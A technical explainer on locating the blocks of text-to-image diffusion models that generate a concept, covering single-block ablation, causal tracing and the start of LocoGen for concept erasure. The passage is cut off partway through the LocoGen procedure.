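# Choosing where to intervene in a diffusion model: locating the blocks that generate a concept

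## What parts of a diffusion model can one intervene on?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written description, the prompt. It starts from random noise and removes it a little at a time until an image remains. Stable Diffusion, its larger successor SDXL and the newer FLUX are well-known examples. These models learn from huge collections of captioned images, so they can produce nudity, trademarked characters and close imitations of particular artists. Cywiński and Deja argue in *SAeUron* (2025) that retraining from scratch on a cleaned collection is too expensive to be practical, so researchers usually alter the finished model instead, which is called concept erasure or unlearning. Many erasure methods act on only a few parts of the network, so someone has to choose which ones. Localisation is the search for the parts that a model depends on to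 generate a concept.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion combines three trained networks. The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one per token (a word or a piece of a word). In version 1.5, it is the text half of CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. The denoising network takes a noisy image, the current step number and the prompt vectors, and estimates the noise. A sampling rule subtracts part of that estimate and feeds the slightly cleaner image back into the same network, typically tens of times.

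The third network, an autoencoder, saves computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues showed in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) that denoising can run on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the latent for a 512 × 512 pixel image is a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each position. The autoencoder turns the final grid back into pixels.

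In training, developers add noise ε to the latent of a captioned image and adjust the weights θ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\rVert^2$$

where z_t is the noisy latent at step t and τ(y) is the encoded prompt. One set of weights serves every step. A changed weight therefore acts throughout the making of an image, whereas a change to activations (the numbers that the network computes for one particular image) can apply to some steps and not to others.

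Prompts usually get an extra push, called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network runs once with the prompt c and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, write the combined estimate as

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)+\alpha\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big)$$

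with α setting the strength. Anyone who intervenes has to decide whether to touch both runs. Basu and colleagues change only the run with the prompt; Cywiński and Deja change both.

### The U-Net and its block names

The denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a U-Net. It shrinks the image representation in stages and then enlarges it again, and each stage on the way up also receives stored output from the matching stage on the way down. The settings file in ferrotorch's *sd v1 5 unet*, a repackaged copy of the model, lists four down blocks and four up blocks. The last down block and the first up block have no cross-attention, the operation through which the prompt enters. Version 1.4, which has the same architecture, has 16 cross-attention layers according to *P+* (2023), a paper on feeding different prompt vectors to different layers. At each of the grid sizes 64, 32 and 16, two of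 these layers are on the way down and three are on the way up, and the remaining layer is at size 8.

| Stage | Grid | Channels (numbers per position) | Cross-attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| down_blocks.0 | 64 × 64 | 320 | down.0.0, down.0.1 |
| down_blocks.1 | 32 × 32 | 640 | down.1.0, down.1.1 |
| down_blocks.2 | 16 × 16 | 1280 | down.2.0, down.2.1 |
| down_blocks.3 | 8 × 8 | 1280 | none |
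| mid_block | 8 × 8 | 1280 | one |
| up_blocks.0 | 8 × 8 | 1280 | none |
| up_blocks.1 | 16 × 16 | 1280 | up.1.0, up.1.1, up.1.2 |
| up_blocks.2 | 32 × 32 | 640 | up.2.0, up.2.1, up.2.2 |
| up_blocks.3 | 64 × 64 | 320 | up.3.0, up.3.1, up.3.2 |

The names count from zero, so "up.1.2", short for up_blocks.1.attentions.2, is the third attention module in the second up block. It is the tenth of the 16 in order of computation. Cywiński and Deja report activations of 16 × 16 × 1280 for up.1.1 and up.1.2, which is consistent with that location. Their description of up.1.2 as the "second to last up-sampling block" conflicts with it, and the code name is safer to rely on. Other studies give only layer numbers, so readers have to check whether the count starts at zero or one and whether it follows the order of computation.

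### What cross-attention computes

Take layer i of the U-Net. Let φ_i(z_t) be the image representation there, with one vector per grid position, and τ(y) the encoded prompt, with one vector per token. The layer has three learned matrices of its own, and Rombach and colleagues define

$$Q=W_Q^{(i)}\varphi_i(z_t),\quad K=W_K^{(i)}\tau(y),\quad V=W_V^{(i)}\tau(y)$$

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

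The product QKᵀ has one entry for every pair of image position and token. Dividing by √d, where d is the dimension of the key vectors, keeps the entries from growing too large, and the softmax turns each position's entries into weights that sum to one. Each position then receives the weighted average of the value vectors. For the prompt "a cat in a garden", the key matrix helps determine how much weight each position gives the token "cat", and the value matrix determines what "cat" adds to the representation at those positions.

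Only the key and value matrices take the prompt as input, and in Stable Diffusion all 16 layers receive the same prompt vectors. Researchers can therefore rewrite these matrices at a few layers, or leave them unchanged and give those layers a different prompt.

### One name for several things

The term "cross-attention block" is misleading, because the code object with this name does much more than cross-attention. *Transformer for Stable Diffusion U-Net*, an annotated version of the code, shows that an attention module normalises its input, runs one or more transformer layers, and adds the result back to the input. Each transformer layer applies self-attention, in which image positions exchange information, then cross-attention, which is the only one of the three operations that uses the prompt, and then a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

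Two studies could both point to up.1.2 after intervening on different parts of it. Cywiński and Deja test a block by replacing it with the identity function, so that its output equals its input. When the block is a whole attention module, this removes self-attention and the feed-forward network along with cross-attention. Basu and colleagues change only the input to the key and value matrices. A style that disappears when the whole module is replaced may have depended on self-attention, which Basu and colleagues' method leaves intact.

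*Training-Free Layout Control with Cross-Attention Guidance* (2023) uses the term for something larger still: an entire stage of the U-Net, with two or three repetitions of self-attention and cross-attention, each preceded by a convolutional residual block. The residual blocks take in the step number, as *A Closer Look at Parameter-Efficient Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2023) describes, so switching off a whole stage would also remove the network's information about how noisy its input is, at least at that stage.

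### SDXL and the diffusion transformers

SDXL is also a U-Net, with 2.6 billion parameters compared with 860 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Podell, English and colleagues moved most of the transformer computation to the coarser grids (*SDXL*, 2023). Each attention module in Stable Diffusion 1.5 has one transformer layer. SDXL has none at the finest level, two per module at the next level and ten per module at the coarsest. Basu and colleagues count 70 cross-attention layers in total. That matches 5 × 2 + 6 × 10 if SDXL keeps the older pattern of two modules per level going down, three going up and one in the middle.

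SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers in 11 modules. Switching off one coarse module removes ten of these layers together, while an experiment on three adjacent layers may stay inside a single module. SDXL also has a second text encoder and, in addition to cross-attention, conditions the network on a pooled vector that summarizes the whole prompt.

Diffusion transformers run the image through a stack of transformer blocks, without the shrinking and enlarging. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 blocks for PixArt-α and 57 for FLUX. PixArt-α takes in the prompt through cross-attention, much as Stable Diffusion does, but uses a different text encoder (T5, a language model from Google). The paper lists ten blocks for SANA, its third model, but the real number is probably nearer twenty, because the paper also describes testing up to about half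 of each model's blocks and its SANA plots run to ten.

FLUX's developers published no technical documentation, but *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025) reconstructs the design from the source code. According to *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of circuits inside FLUX, the 57 blocks consist of 19 double-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream blocks. A double-stream block keeps separate weights for text and image tokens and lets the two interact through joint attention, in which every token can draw on every other. A single-stream block puts both into one sequence and processes them with shared weights.

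Neither kind of block has a cross-attention layer that one could remove. The text representation changes from block to block, so block 30 no longer receives the encoder's original output. In the single-stream blocks, the same key matrix handles both text and image, so an edit aimed at one will also affect the other. That may be why *SHIFT* (2026), a method for steering FLUX.1 during generation, works mainly in the double-stream blocks. FLUX also feeds a pooled CLIP vector of the prompt, combined with the step number, into the modulation of its blocks. Changing the text tokens at a chosen block does not remove the prompt information in this vector.

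### Three ways to change the model, and why each needs a place

The quickest kind of edit computes new weights from a formula, with no training. Basu and colleagues do this for the key and value matrices of a few cross-attention layers. Some earlier methods applied a formula to every layer, so choosing a location is optional. But each rewritten matrix also processes every other prompt, so rewriting fewer of them reduces the risk of side effects.

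Fine-tuning means further training on examples. Zarei and colleagues pair a target such as "the Batman" with a neutral anchor such as "a character". They generate an image x from the anchor prompt, and then train the model to denoise x when it receives the target prompt c*:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^{*},t)\rVert^2$$

After enough steps, the model treats the target as if it were the anchor. Full fine-tuning updates all 28 blocks of PixArt-α. Zarei and colleagues choose only five to update, to save memory and time and to protect unrelated concepts.

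Changing activations leaves the weights as they were. The intervention happens while the image is being made, at the output of some block, and so it cannot even begin without a location. This is plainest with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a few active features. Let x be the vector at one image position. The version that Cywiński and Deja use computes

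$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x-b_{pre})\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{dec}\,z+b_{pre}$$

In their case x has 1,280 entries and z has 20,480, of which TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. Training pushes x̂ towards x. If training goes well, single features correspond to recognisable things, such as an artistic style, and a researcher can change that feature, decode the result and pass it on to the next block. But a sparse autoencoder learns the activations of the block that supplied its training data. Using another block requires training a new autoencoder, so researchers have to choose the block before doing most of the work.

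Researchers use the word "ablation" in different ways. In interpretability research it means switching off a component to see what changes, as when Cywiński and Deja replace a block with the identity. In the erasure literature it can mean removing a concept from a model, as in "concept ablation", an earlier method that Zarei and colleagues follow. Cywiński and Deja also use it for multiplying features by a negative number, which is stronger than switching them off. Below, "ablation" means only switching off a component.

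### How researchers measure the result

The CLIP score compares an image with a text by turning both into vectors, and it is high when the vectors point in similar directions. If a concept has been erased successfully, the score between the image and the concept's name should drop. Zarei and colleagues also use a yes-or-no version, which checks whether the image is closer to the target text or to the anchor text. For some concepts they use LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to make this check.

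They consider both tools less reliable for style, so for style they use the CSD score, which comes from a model trained to compare the styles of images. A higher score means the styles are more alike. In the appendix, they sometimes call the score a "distance", although it falls as a style disappears, and they treat a style as gone at a threshold of 0.82. Images with the style fully present score around 0.85 for artists such as Van Gogh, so the informative range is narrow.

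FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures the quality of a whole set of images. An image-recognition network converts generated and real images into feature vectors, and FID compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better, but neither FID nor the CLIP score reliably matches human judgement. When Podell and colleagues had users choose among four systems, the two SDXL variants received about 85% of the votes and Stable Diffusion 1.5 received 7.91%, yet FID and CLIP scores did not show the improvement.

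UnlearnCanvas is a benchmark for erasure. It covers 50 styles and 20 objects, and supplies a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model fine-tuned on them and classifiers that recognise each style and object. Suppose the task is to remove the Cartoon style. Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of images from Cartoon prompts that the style classifier does not label Cartoon. In-domain retention (IRA) is the share of images in other styles that it still labels correctly. Cross-domain retention (CRA) is the share of images whose object is still labelled correctly, so it drops if the model can no longer generate recognisable cats.

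UA means little without IRA and CRA, since a model that produced only grey fog would score very well on it. UCE, an erasure method that edits cross-attention weights by formula, reaches 98.40% UA on styles on the benchmark, but its IRA is 60.22% and its CRA is 47.71%, so the classifier fails to recognise more than half of the objects. UA can also understate erasure, though this is a smaller flaw. Cywiński and Deja observe that when an object is removed and nothing replaces it, the classifier's label becomes close to random. Some of those labels will match the removed object, so a complete erasure is scored as a partial failure.

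## How does switching off one block at a time locate a concept?

To find which block of Stable Diffusion produces the Cartoon style, a researcher can switch one block off, generate the same pictures again and check whether they still look like cartoons. Repeating this for every block ranks the blocks by how much they affect the style. This method, called single-block ablation, requires no training, only a copy of the model and a way to score its images.

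### The procedure

1. Write a set of prompts that contain the concept, and fix a noise seed (the number that determines the starting noise) for each.
2. Generate the baseline images with the intact model and score how strongly they show the concept.
3. Switch off one block by replacing it with the identity function.
4. Generate the images again from the same prompts and seeds.
5. Score the new images and subtract this score from the baseline. The difference is the loss of the concept for that block.
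6. Restore the block, and repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next one.
7. Pick the block with the largest loss.

"Loss" here means lost score and has nothing to do with the training objective. Let S_c(M) be the average score for concept c over the images from model M, and let M₋b be the same model with block b switched off. The search computes

$$L_c(b)=S_c(M)-S_c(M_{-b}),\qquad b^{*}=\arg\max_b L_c(b)$$

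For the 16 attention modules of Stable Diffusion 1.5, that means 17 sets of images, including the baseline.

The seeds have to stay fixed because a new seed changes the whole composition, even when the prompt is the same. With the same starting noise, any difference between the two images comes from the switched-off block. Some samplers add fresh noise at every step, which the researcher also has to fix.

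The prompts should vary everything except the concept. If every test picture showed a cat, a block that matters only for cats could look like a style block. Cywiński and Deja use a suitable set of prompts later in their method, to choose autoencoder features. The set combines each of twenty scenes, such as a bear dressed as a medieval knight, with the name of every style. Images from such a set can be scored for both style and object.

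Guidance complicates step 3, because the researcher can switch the block off in both runs of the network or only in the run with the prompt. Let δ_c be the error that the missing block causes in the estimate with the prompt, and δ_u the error in the estimate without it. By the guidance formula given earlier, the combined estimate changes by

$$(1+\alpha)\,\delta_c-\alpha\,\delta_u$$

If the block is off in both runs and the errors are equal, the total error is δ_c. If the block is off only in the run with the prompt, δ_u is zero and the total error is (1+α)δ_c, or 7.5δ_c when α is 6.5. Switching the block off in both runs is therefore usually better. General damage to the image then largely cancels out of the amplified part, leaving the damage that depends on the prompt.

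### Why the identity function works

Many neural networks, including these, use residual connections, where a block computes a function f of its input x and outputs x + f(x). Replacing the block with the identity makes the output just x, which removes the block's contribution but keeps everything that earlier blocks computed.

Switching off a block by passing its input through unchanged works only if its input and output have the same shape. This is true of an attention module in Stable Diffusion, which returns a grid of the same size with the same number of channels. It usually isn't true of a whole U-Net stage, which changes the grid size or the number of channels. Nor is it true of the convolutional residual blocks in the upsampling half, which also take in stored output from the downsampling half and so receive more channels than they return.

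Residual connections also make it possible to write down what an ablation changes. In a diffusion transformer, block l turns x_l into x_l + f_l(x_l). If block k is off, the blocks after it receive altered inputs x′_l, and the final representation changes by

$$-f_k(x_k)+\sum_{l>k}\big[f_l(x'_l)-f_l(x_l)\big]$$

The term f_k(x_k) is what block k would have added. The sum is the change in what all the later blocks add. Only the combined effect reaches the image, so a large loss doesn't prove that block k itself computed the concept. The formula covers a single run of the network. From the second denoising step on, the latent is different too, so even the blocks before k receive changed inputs.

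Researchers can also switch a block off by setting its output to zero or to an average.

| Replacement | Output | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | x | everything the block adds |
| Zero | 0 | everything the block adds, and everything that reached it from earlier blocks |
| Average | x + f̄ | only the part of the addition that differs from the average |

Zeroing a whole block's output is too destructive for this purpose. In a plain stack of blocks, it would erase everything the earlier blocks computed. A U-Net would lose less, because its skip connections still carry earlier outputs to the later stages. The term "zero ablation" is ambiguous, because some researchers use it for setting only f(x) to zero, which is the same as replacing the block with the identity.

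Replacing a block's output with its average is a more serious alternative. As an invented example, suppose one of the numbers that a block adds is always between 4 and 6, depending on the style, and averages 5. Using the identity removes the whole amount, about 5. If later blocks rely on a value near 5, the image gets worse for reasons unrelated to style. Using the average changes the number by at most 1 and removes only the information about style.

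But the researcher then has to choose which images to average over. If they are all cartoons, the average preserves the Cartoon style and the test fails. Each denoising step should probably also have its own average, since a block acts differently on near-pure noise than on an almost finished picture. Using the identity requires neither decision, so it is a practical place to start.

### How Cywiński and Deja chose their blocks

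Cywiński and Deja had to choose blocks before they could train the autoencoders for SAeUron, their erasure method. They considered only cross-attention blocks, citing earlier work by Basu and colleagues on those layers. They replaced each of these blocks in turn with the identity and, for each attribute, picked the block whose replacement caused the most severe degradation.

For styles, Cywiński and Deja chose up.1.2. Switching it off removed the original style almost entirely. For objects, they chose up.1.1, the module just before it. Switching that off had a weaker effect, leaving the objects visible but more degraded than when any other block was off. The trained autoencoders they released are for these two blocks.

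The published evidence for the choice is thin. The appendix to the ICML 2025 version shows example images with and without each of the two chosen blocks. It doesn't give the score for each block, the number of prompts or the scoring rule, so a reader can't tell whether up.1.2 scored much higher than the next candidate or only slightly higher.

This matters more for objects than for styles. A style that almost vanishes is striking even in a few pictures. The claim about up.1.1 compares it with the other blocks, but the figure doesn't show images with those blocks switched off. Picking the block with the largest loss also always selects one block, even if a dozen contribute about equally. Several blocks may well generate objects, with up.1.1 contributing slightly more than the others. A table of the loss for each block would have shown whether this is the case, with little extra work, since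 the images already existed.

Cywiński and Deja also trained an autoencoder to remove nudity, again at up.1.1, but in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead of the model supplied with UnlearnCanvas. The search in their appendix covers only styles and objects, so they seem to have assumed that nudity behaves like an object. That assumption is plausible. Erasure worked well for both nudity and styles, so both blocks were at least workable choices.

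### When the largest loss picks the wrong block

Some blocks are necessary for making any sensible picture at all. Switching one of them off destroys the style along with everything else, so it can easily come first in a search for the style. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Style accuracy | Object accuracy | Style loss | Object loss | Style loss minus object loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
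| Intact model | 95 | 95 | | | |
| Without block A | 20 | 25 | 75 | 70 | 5 |
| Without block B | 30 | 90 | 65 | 5 | 60 |

The procedure above picks A, because its style loss of 75 is larger than B's 65. But the model can hardly draw anything without A, so the loss isn't specific to style. Switching off B removes the style but leaves the objects nearly as good as before. Subtracting the object loss from the style loss gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 60, so the search now picks B. To search for objects, the researcher would subtract the style loss from the object loss.

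The correction requires a second score for each image, which is easy to get with the UnlearnCanvas classifiers. Cywiński and Deja describe their criterion only as the degradation of the targeted attribute. They may also have looked at the rest of the image. This would be worth knowing for up.1.1, because one would expect badly drawn objects after removing either an object block or a block that matters for image quality in general.

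Subtracting the drop in object accuracy from the drop in style accuracy treats a point of each as equivalent, but the two classifiers may not be equally sensitive. A little blur could lower style accuracy by 30 points and object accuracy by only 5, and nearly every block would then look like a style block. One remedy is to compare each block's difference with that of a typical block. If the typical difference is about 25 points, a difference of 60 still stands out, but a difference of 30 means very little.

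Object accuracy can show that block B is about style, but not that it is specific to Cartoon, so the researcher also has to score other styles. If switching off B lowers the scores for Van Gogh and Ukiyo-e as much as the score for Cartoon, then B serves styles in general, and leaving it off to remove Cartoon would remove the other styles too. SAeUron avoids this by leaving the block on and changing only the features for the unwanted style, which it finds in a separate step.

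### Vital layers in FLUX

*Stable Flow* (Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues, 2024) uses the same test for a different purpose, editing images with FLUX, for instance to put a hat on a dog without changing the dog. The method generates the original and edited images side by side. At certain layers, it replaces the attention keys and values for the edited image's positions with those from the original. Researchers had a fair idea of which layers to use for this in a U-Net but no idea in FLUX, so Avrahami and colleagues switched off FLUX's 57 blocks one at a time. The paper calls these blocks layers and numbers them from zero.

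The supplement gives the details. Avrahami and colleagues had ChatGPT write 64 prompts, each describing one main object in some setting, and generated an image for each prompt in 15 denoising steps. Then they bypassed each layer in turn, leaving only its residual connection, which is the same as the identity replacement, and generated the 64 images again. That makes 3,648 images in addition to the baseline. To compare each new image with its original, they used DINOv2, an image-recognition network that converts pictures into vectors. With d for the similarity, s_i for the seeds and p_i for the prompts, the vitality of layer ℓ is

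$$\mathrm{vitality}(\ell)=1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big(M(s_i,p_i),\,M_{-\ell}(s_i,p_i)\big),\qquad k=64$$

A layer that makes no difference has a vitality of zero. A layer formally counts as vital if its vitality reaches a threshold τ. The supplement lists exactly ten vital layers for each of four similarity measures, so the cutoff used in practice may have been a fixed number of layers.

For FLUX.1-dev, the vital layers are 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56, although layer 2 was not needed for editing. For Stable Diffusion 3, another diffusion transformer, they are 0, 7, 8 and 9. Layers 17 and 18 of FLUX are its last two double-stream blocks, just before text and image merge into one sequence, and layer 56 is its last block. Avrahami and colleagues found no simple relation between a layer's position and its importance.

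The kind of damage varies widely between layers. Avrahami and colleagues show that the model produces pure noise without layer 0. Without layer 18 it still makes a proper picture, but the overall structure and the identity of the subject change. Without layer 56, only texture and fine details change. Bypassing layer 5 or layer 52 makes little difference.

Eight of the top ten layers (0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 53, 54 and 56) are the same under all four similarity measures. The remaining two are 25 and 28 under both DINOv2 and its predecessor DINOv1, 3 and 4 under CLIP, and 4 and 6 under LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference. Avrahami and colleagues found that the choice of measure had a negligible effect on edited images, which makes sense because the layers that differ are so close to the cutoff.

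The spread between images also makes the order of layers with similar averages uncertain. The supplement lists a "variance" for each layer, but these figures are probably standard deviations, since they would be very large variances for similarities that mostly lie above 0.8. For layer 25 the figure is 0.086, which gives a standard error of about 0.011 when divided by the square root of 64, the number of prompts. Comparisons between layers are somewhat more precise because all layers share the same prompts, but two layers whose averages differ by only a hundredth could easily change places with another 64 prompts. The top of the list is much more certain, because the similarity for the first few layers was so close to zero that Avrahami and colleagues left them off the plot.

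The list of vital layers worked for editing. Using the original image's attention features in all 57 layers made the model copy that image regardless of the new prompt, while using them only in the non-vital layers lost much of the resemblance to the original. Avrahami and colleagues could remove a fifth of the layers from the list without visible harm, but faces and backgrounds began to change when they removed more.

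This list is poorly suited to finding the source of a concept, however, because vitality measures any change to the image. Removing one layer might turn a painted cat into a photographed cat, while removing another might replace the cat with a different one. If the similarity falls by the same amount, the two layers are equally vital. Layer 0, the real counterpart of the invented block A, has one of the highest vitalities. It would also come near the top of a plain search for Cartoon, nudity or Van Gogh, since removing it leaves pure noise, which contains none of them.

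The opposite error is also possible. If a layer matters only for Van Gogh's style and one of the 64 prompts mentions him, removing the layer might lower the similarity for that image from 1 to 0.4 and leave the other 63 images unchanged. The vitality would then be 0.6 / 64, or about 0.009, and the layer would look useless. If no prompt mentioned Van Gogh, the vitality would be zero. A search for a concept needs prompts that contain the concept and a score that responds to it, but *Stable Flow* did not need either for its purpose.

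### Later blocks receive unfamiliar inputs

In ordinary training every block is always on, so later blocks learn to process representations that all the earlier blocks contributed to. When a researcher switches one off, the blocks after it receive a kind of input that was absent from training, and nobody can predict their output.

For example, FLUX produces noise without layer 0. This could be because layer 0 computes something essential about the picture. It could also be because layer 0 performs a routine step, such as bringing the numbers into the range that layer 1 requires, and the remaining 56 layers fail without it. In the formula for the total change, the damage is in f_k(x_k) under the first explanation and in the sum over later blocks under the second, but the image is the same in both cases.

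Removing an early block can disrupt more of the model than removing a late one, because more blocks come after it. Layer 56 is the last block, so removing it disrupts no others, and only texture changes. Position can't be the whole explanation, because layer 5 has 51 blocks after it and removing it barely affects FLUX's output.

The error can grow over repeated steps because the sampler uses the faulty estimate to update the latent, and the next step starts from there. Even if the error in a single step is small, after 15 or 50 steps the latent may be unlike any the network was trained on at that noise level. The scoring model may also receive images unlike its training data. A style classifier trained on proper pictures will still assign a style to a ruined one, and that label may be arbitrary.

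Replacing a block's contribution with its average disrupts later blocks less than removing it, because their inputs stay closer to normal. Another option is to reduce the contribution gradually, using x + s·f(x) and lowering s from 1 to 0. If the style fades at s = 0.6 while the objects still look right, the block is probably involved in style. If nothing changes until s = 0.2 and then the whole image becomes incoherent, losing the style at s = 0 is weak evidence that the block controls it. This method multiplies the number of images by the number of values tried, so it makes most sense for the few highest-ranked blocks.

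### Blocks that can replace each other

Unfamiliar inputs tend to make a block look more important than it is, while redundancy tends to make it look less important. Suppose that either block C or block D can produce a style on its own. With invented numbers again, style accuracy is 95 for the intact model, 93 without C, 92 without D and 25 without both. Switching off C alone loses 2 points and switching off D alone loses 3, so both blocks rank near the bottom, although the style depends on them almost completely.

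A small loss therefore means only that the model can do without this block while all the others are working. In FLUX, ten of the 57 layers were counted as vital and the other 47 as non-vital, but it would be very surprising if the model could lose all 47 together and still draw a dog. Many of them must be doing something that other layers can make up for when only one is missing.

Conversely, if a style needs both E and F, switching off either one may lower the score by 60 points, and switching off both may also lower it by 60. Each block then seems to account for the entire effect. Losses from single-block ablation don't add up to a total, so a researcher can't read them as percentages of responsibility.

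Testing every pair would reveal both patterns, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 120 pairs among its 16 attention modules, and FLUX has 1,596 among its 57 blocks. Switching off a window of adjacent blocks requires far fewer tests, and it finds C and D if they are neighbours but not if they are at opposite ends of the network.

Redundancy is the more troublesome flaw for erasure. If block A ranks too high, the ruined pictures make the error obvious. But if another block can substitute for the one switched off, nothing during the search reveals it. The researcher edits the block with the largest loss and the concept becomes weaker, but whatever remains may come from blocks that ranked low.

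### Where the concept comes in

Even if switching off a block removes much of the style and none of the objects, the result doesn't show whether the block read the style from the prompt or worked on a style already in the image, for instance by spreading it consistently over the picture.

A block can work on a style that is already there, because after a few denoising steps the concept is present in the latent as well as in the prompt. Cywiński and Deja provide some evidence of this. They collected autoencoder features from the run without the prompt, so the text had no direct influence, and used a simple classifier to identify the object in the picture. When the classifier used all the features, its accuracy rose as denoising progressed, so the network could get information about the object from the half-finished image without direct access to the prompt.

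Whether a block introduces a style or continues one that entered elsewhere may not matter much for training an autoencoder on the block's output, since the features are there either way. It matters a great deal for editing the key and value matrices, which act only on input from the prompt. If up.1.2 mostly continues an existing style, rewriting its matrices could have very little effect on that style, even though switching the module off removes it.

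## How do prompt swaps and restored hidden states locate a concept?

Switching off a block can't show whether the block got the concept from the prompt or from what was already in the image. Causal tracing and prompt swaps come closer to showing this, and both leave every block running. Causal tracing corrupts the prompt, then restores one hidden state (the output of one layer) at a time to see which one brings the concept back. A prompt swap gives a few layers a prompt without the concept while the other layers keep the original.

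### How causal tracing works

Researchers first used causal tracing on language models, to find the layers that recall facts. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For a prompt such as "airplane in the style of van gogh", the search through the U-Net goes like this:

1. Generate the image normally and store the layers' outputs at every denoising step. This is the clean run.
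2. Add random noise to the vectors for "van gogh" and generate the image again. In this corrupted run the style disappears.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but at every step replace one layer's output with the stored output from the clean run.
4. Score how well the new image matches the original prompt, then go back to step 3 with the next layer.

A layer that brings the style back on its own counts as a causal state. With x_a for the image after restoring layer a, x_corr for the corrupted image and c for the original prompt, the paper defines the effect of the layer as

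$$\mathrm{AIE}(a)=\big|\,\mathrm{CLIP}(x_a,c)-\mathrm{CLIP}(x_{corr},c)\,\big|$$

AIE stands for average indirect effect. The corrupted image is the same for every layer, so Basu and colleagues leave out the second term and compare layers by CLIP(x_a, c) alone. This is also safer, because the formula's absolute value would give credit to a layer that made the image worse.

To set a threshold for the CLIP score, the researchers had people look at restored images for ten prompts per attribute and mark the layers that worked. They averaged the CLIP scores for each layer that worked on all ten prompts, then used the lowest average as the threshold for the full set of prompts. The threshold is therefore partly based on human judgement, but it depends on few prompts and on the lowest-scoring approved layer.

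The full set has 168 prompts for objects, 560 for style, 560 for colour and 56 for actions. Basu and colleagues also wrote prompts about viewpoint and the number of objects, but largely set them aside because the intact model often failed to follow them. Tracing requires a clean run that shows the concept, since otherwise there is nothing to restore.

They test smaller units than the attention modules in the previous section. They test the self-attention, cross-attention and feed-forward layers in each of the 16 modules separately, for a total of 48 layers, along with 22 convolutional residual blocks. The combined total of 70 matches the number of cross-attention layers in SDXL only by coincidence.

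### Many causal states in the U-Net, one in the text encoder

Causal states were spread across the U-Net, most densely in the up blocks, and their locations differed between attributes. They included the network's first self-attention layer for style, a residual block in the second down block for objects, and a feed-forward network in the same down block for colour. Cross-attention layers had little effect, except the one in the middle block, which could restore actions such as running or eating.

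This is surprising at first, because the prompt enters this U-Net only through cross-attention. But a restored output can carry much more than text. In an appendix, Basu and colleagues replaced the entire prompt with noise at every cross-attention layer after the restored one. Restoring the residual block that was causal for objects still brought the right objects back, so the image representation at that point evidently held enough information for the rest of the network to generate them without the prompt.

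The result for style needs even more care because the first self-attention layer comes before the first cross-attention layer, so within a single denoising step, no information from the prompt has reached it. If the clean and corrupted runs start from the same noise, the layer's output at the first step is identical in both, and restoring it changes nothing. From the second step on, the clean run has a different latent that already contains some of Van Gogh's style, so restoring the layer copies that style into the corrupted run.

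Basu and colleagues write that this layer stores knowledge about style. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that the layer's output contains enough of the style to steer the rest of the run. Other layers may have put the style there at earlier steps. The search can't separate the two explanations because it restores a layer at every step. Restoring this layer only at the first step would be a useful check.

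The text encoder gave a much simpler result. It has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a small feed-forward network. Basu and colleagues restored the output of one layer for one token at a time and found only one causal state, the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject. This state was the same for objects, style, colour and actions, and they found it again in the larger text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1.

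They also tested this answer by editing. A formula-based change to the text encoder's first self-attention layer removed styles and objects, while the same kind of change to the other eleven left them in place. The text encoder finding is therefore much better supported than the U-Net finding, for which they didn't try a corresponding edit.

The single state may partly reflect how noise spreads through CLIP's text encoder, where each token's state depends on the tokens before it. By the fifth block, the noise has had several blocks in which to spread to the tokens after "van gogh", and restoring one token no longer repairs the others. After an early restoration, the remaining blocks can still pass on the clean version. This would make the first layer the best place to restore a concept even if later layers also process it substantially.

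### Why tracing did not carry over to newer models

In 2024, Basu and colleagues ran causal tracing on SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, an image generator that works on pixels instead of a compressed latent. Neither model had a single causal state in its text encoder. They didn't find a strong causal state in DeepFloyd's U-Net either. The quick edit to the first layer of the text encoder therefore had no obvious counterpart in these models.

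Their text encoders may explain part of this. SDXL has two, so restoring a state in one leaves the noise in the other. DeepFloyd uses T5, in which every token can attend to every other token, so noise from the subject can spread in both directions from the first layer on. Both would make it hard for any one state to repair the prompt, though there is no direct evidence here for either explanation.

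A trace can also fail even when a small group of layers is responsible for the concept. If a style returns only when three layers are restored together, restoring them one at a time won't reveal them. This is a reason to test several layers at once, as LocoGen does.

### LocoGen: a different prompt for a few layers

Basu and colleagues introduced the search method LocoGen in the same 2024 paper. It works on the cross-attention layers of the U-Net, where different layers can receive different prompts.

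Take Van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 16 cross-attention layers. The original prompts ask for pictures "in the style of Van Gogh", and the replacement is "a painting". The search then runs as follows:

1. Choose a window size m, for example three adjacent layers.
2. Give the first m layers "a painting" and all the other layers the Van Gogh prompt, and generate an image.
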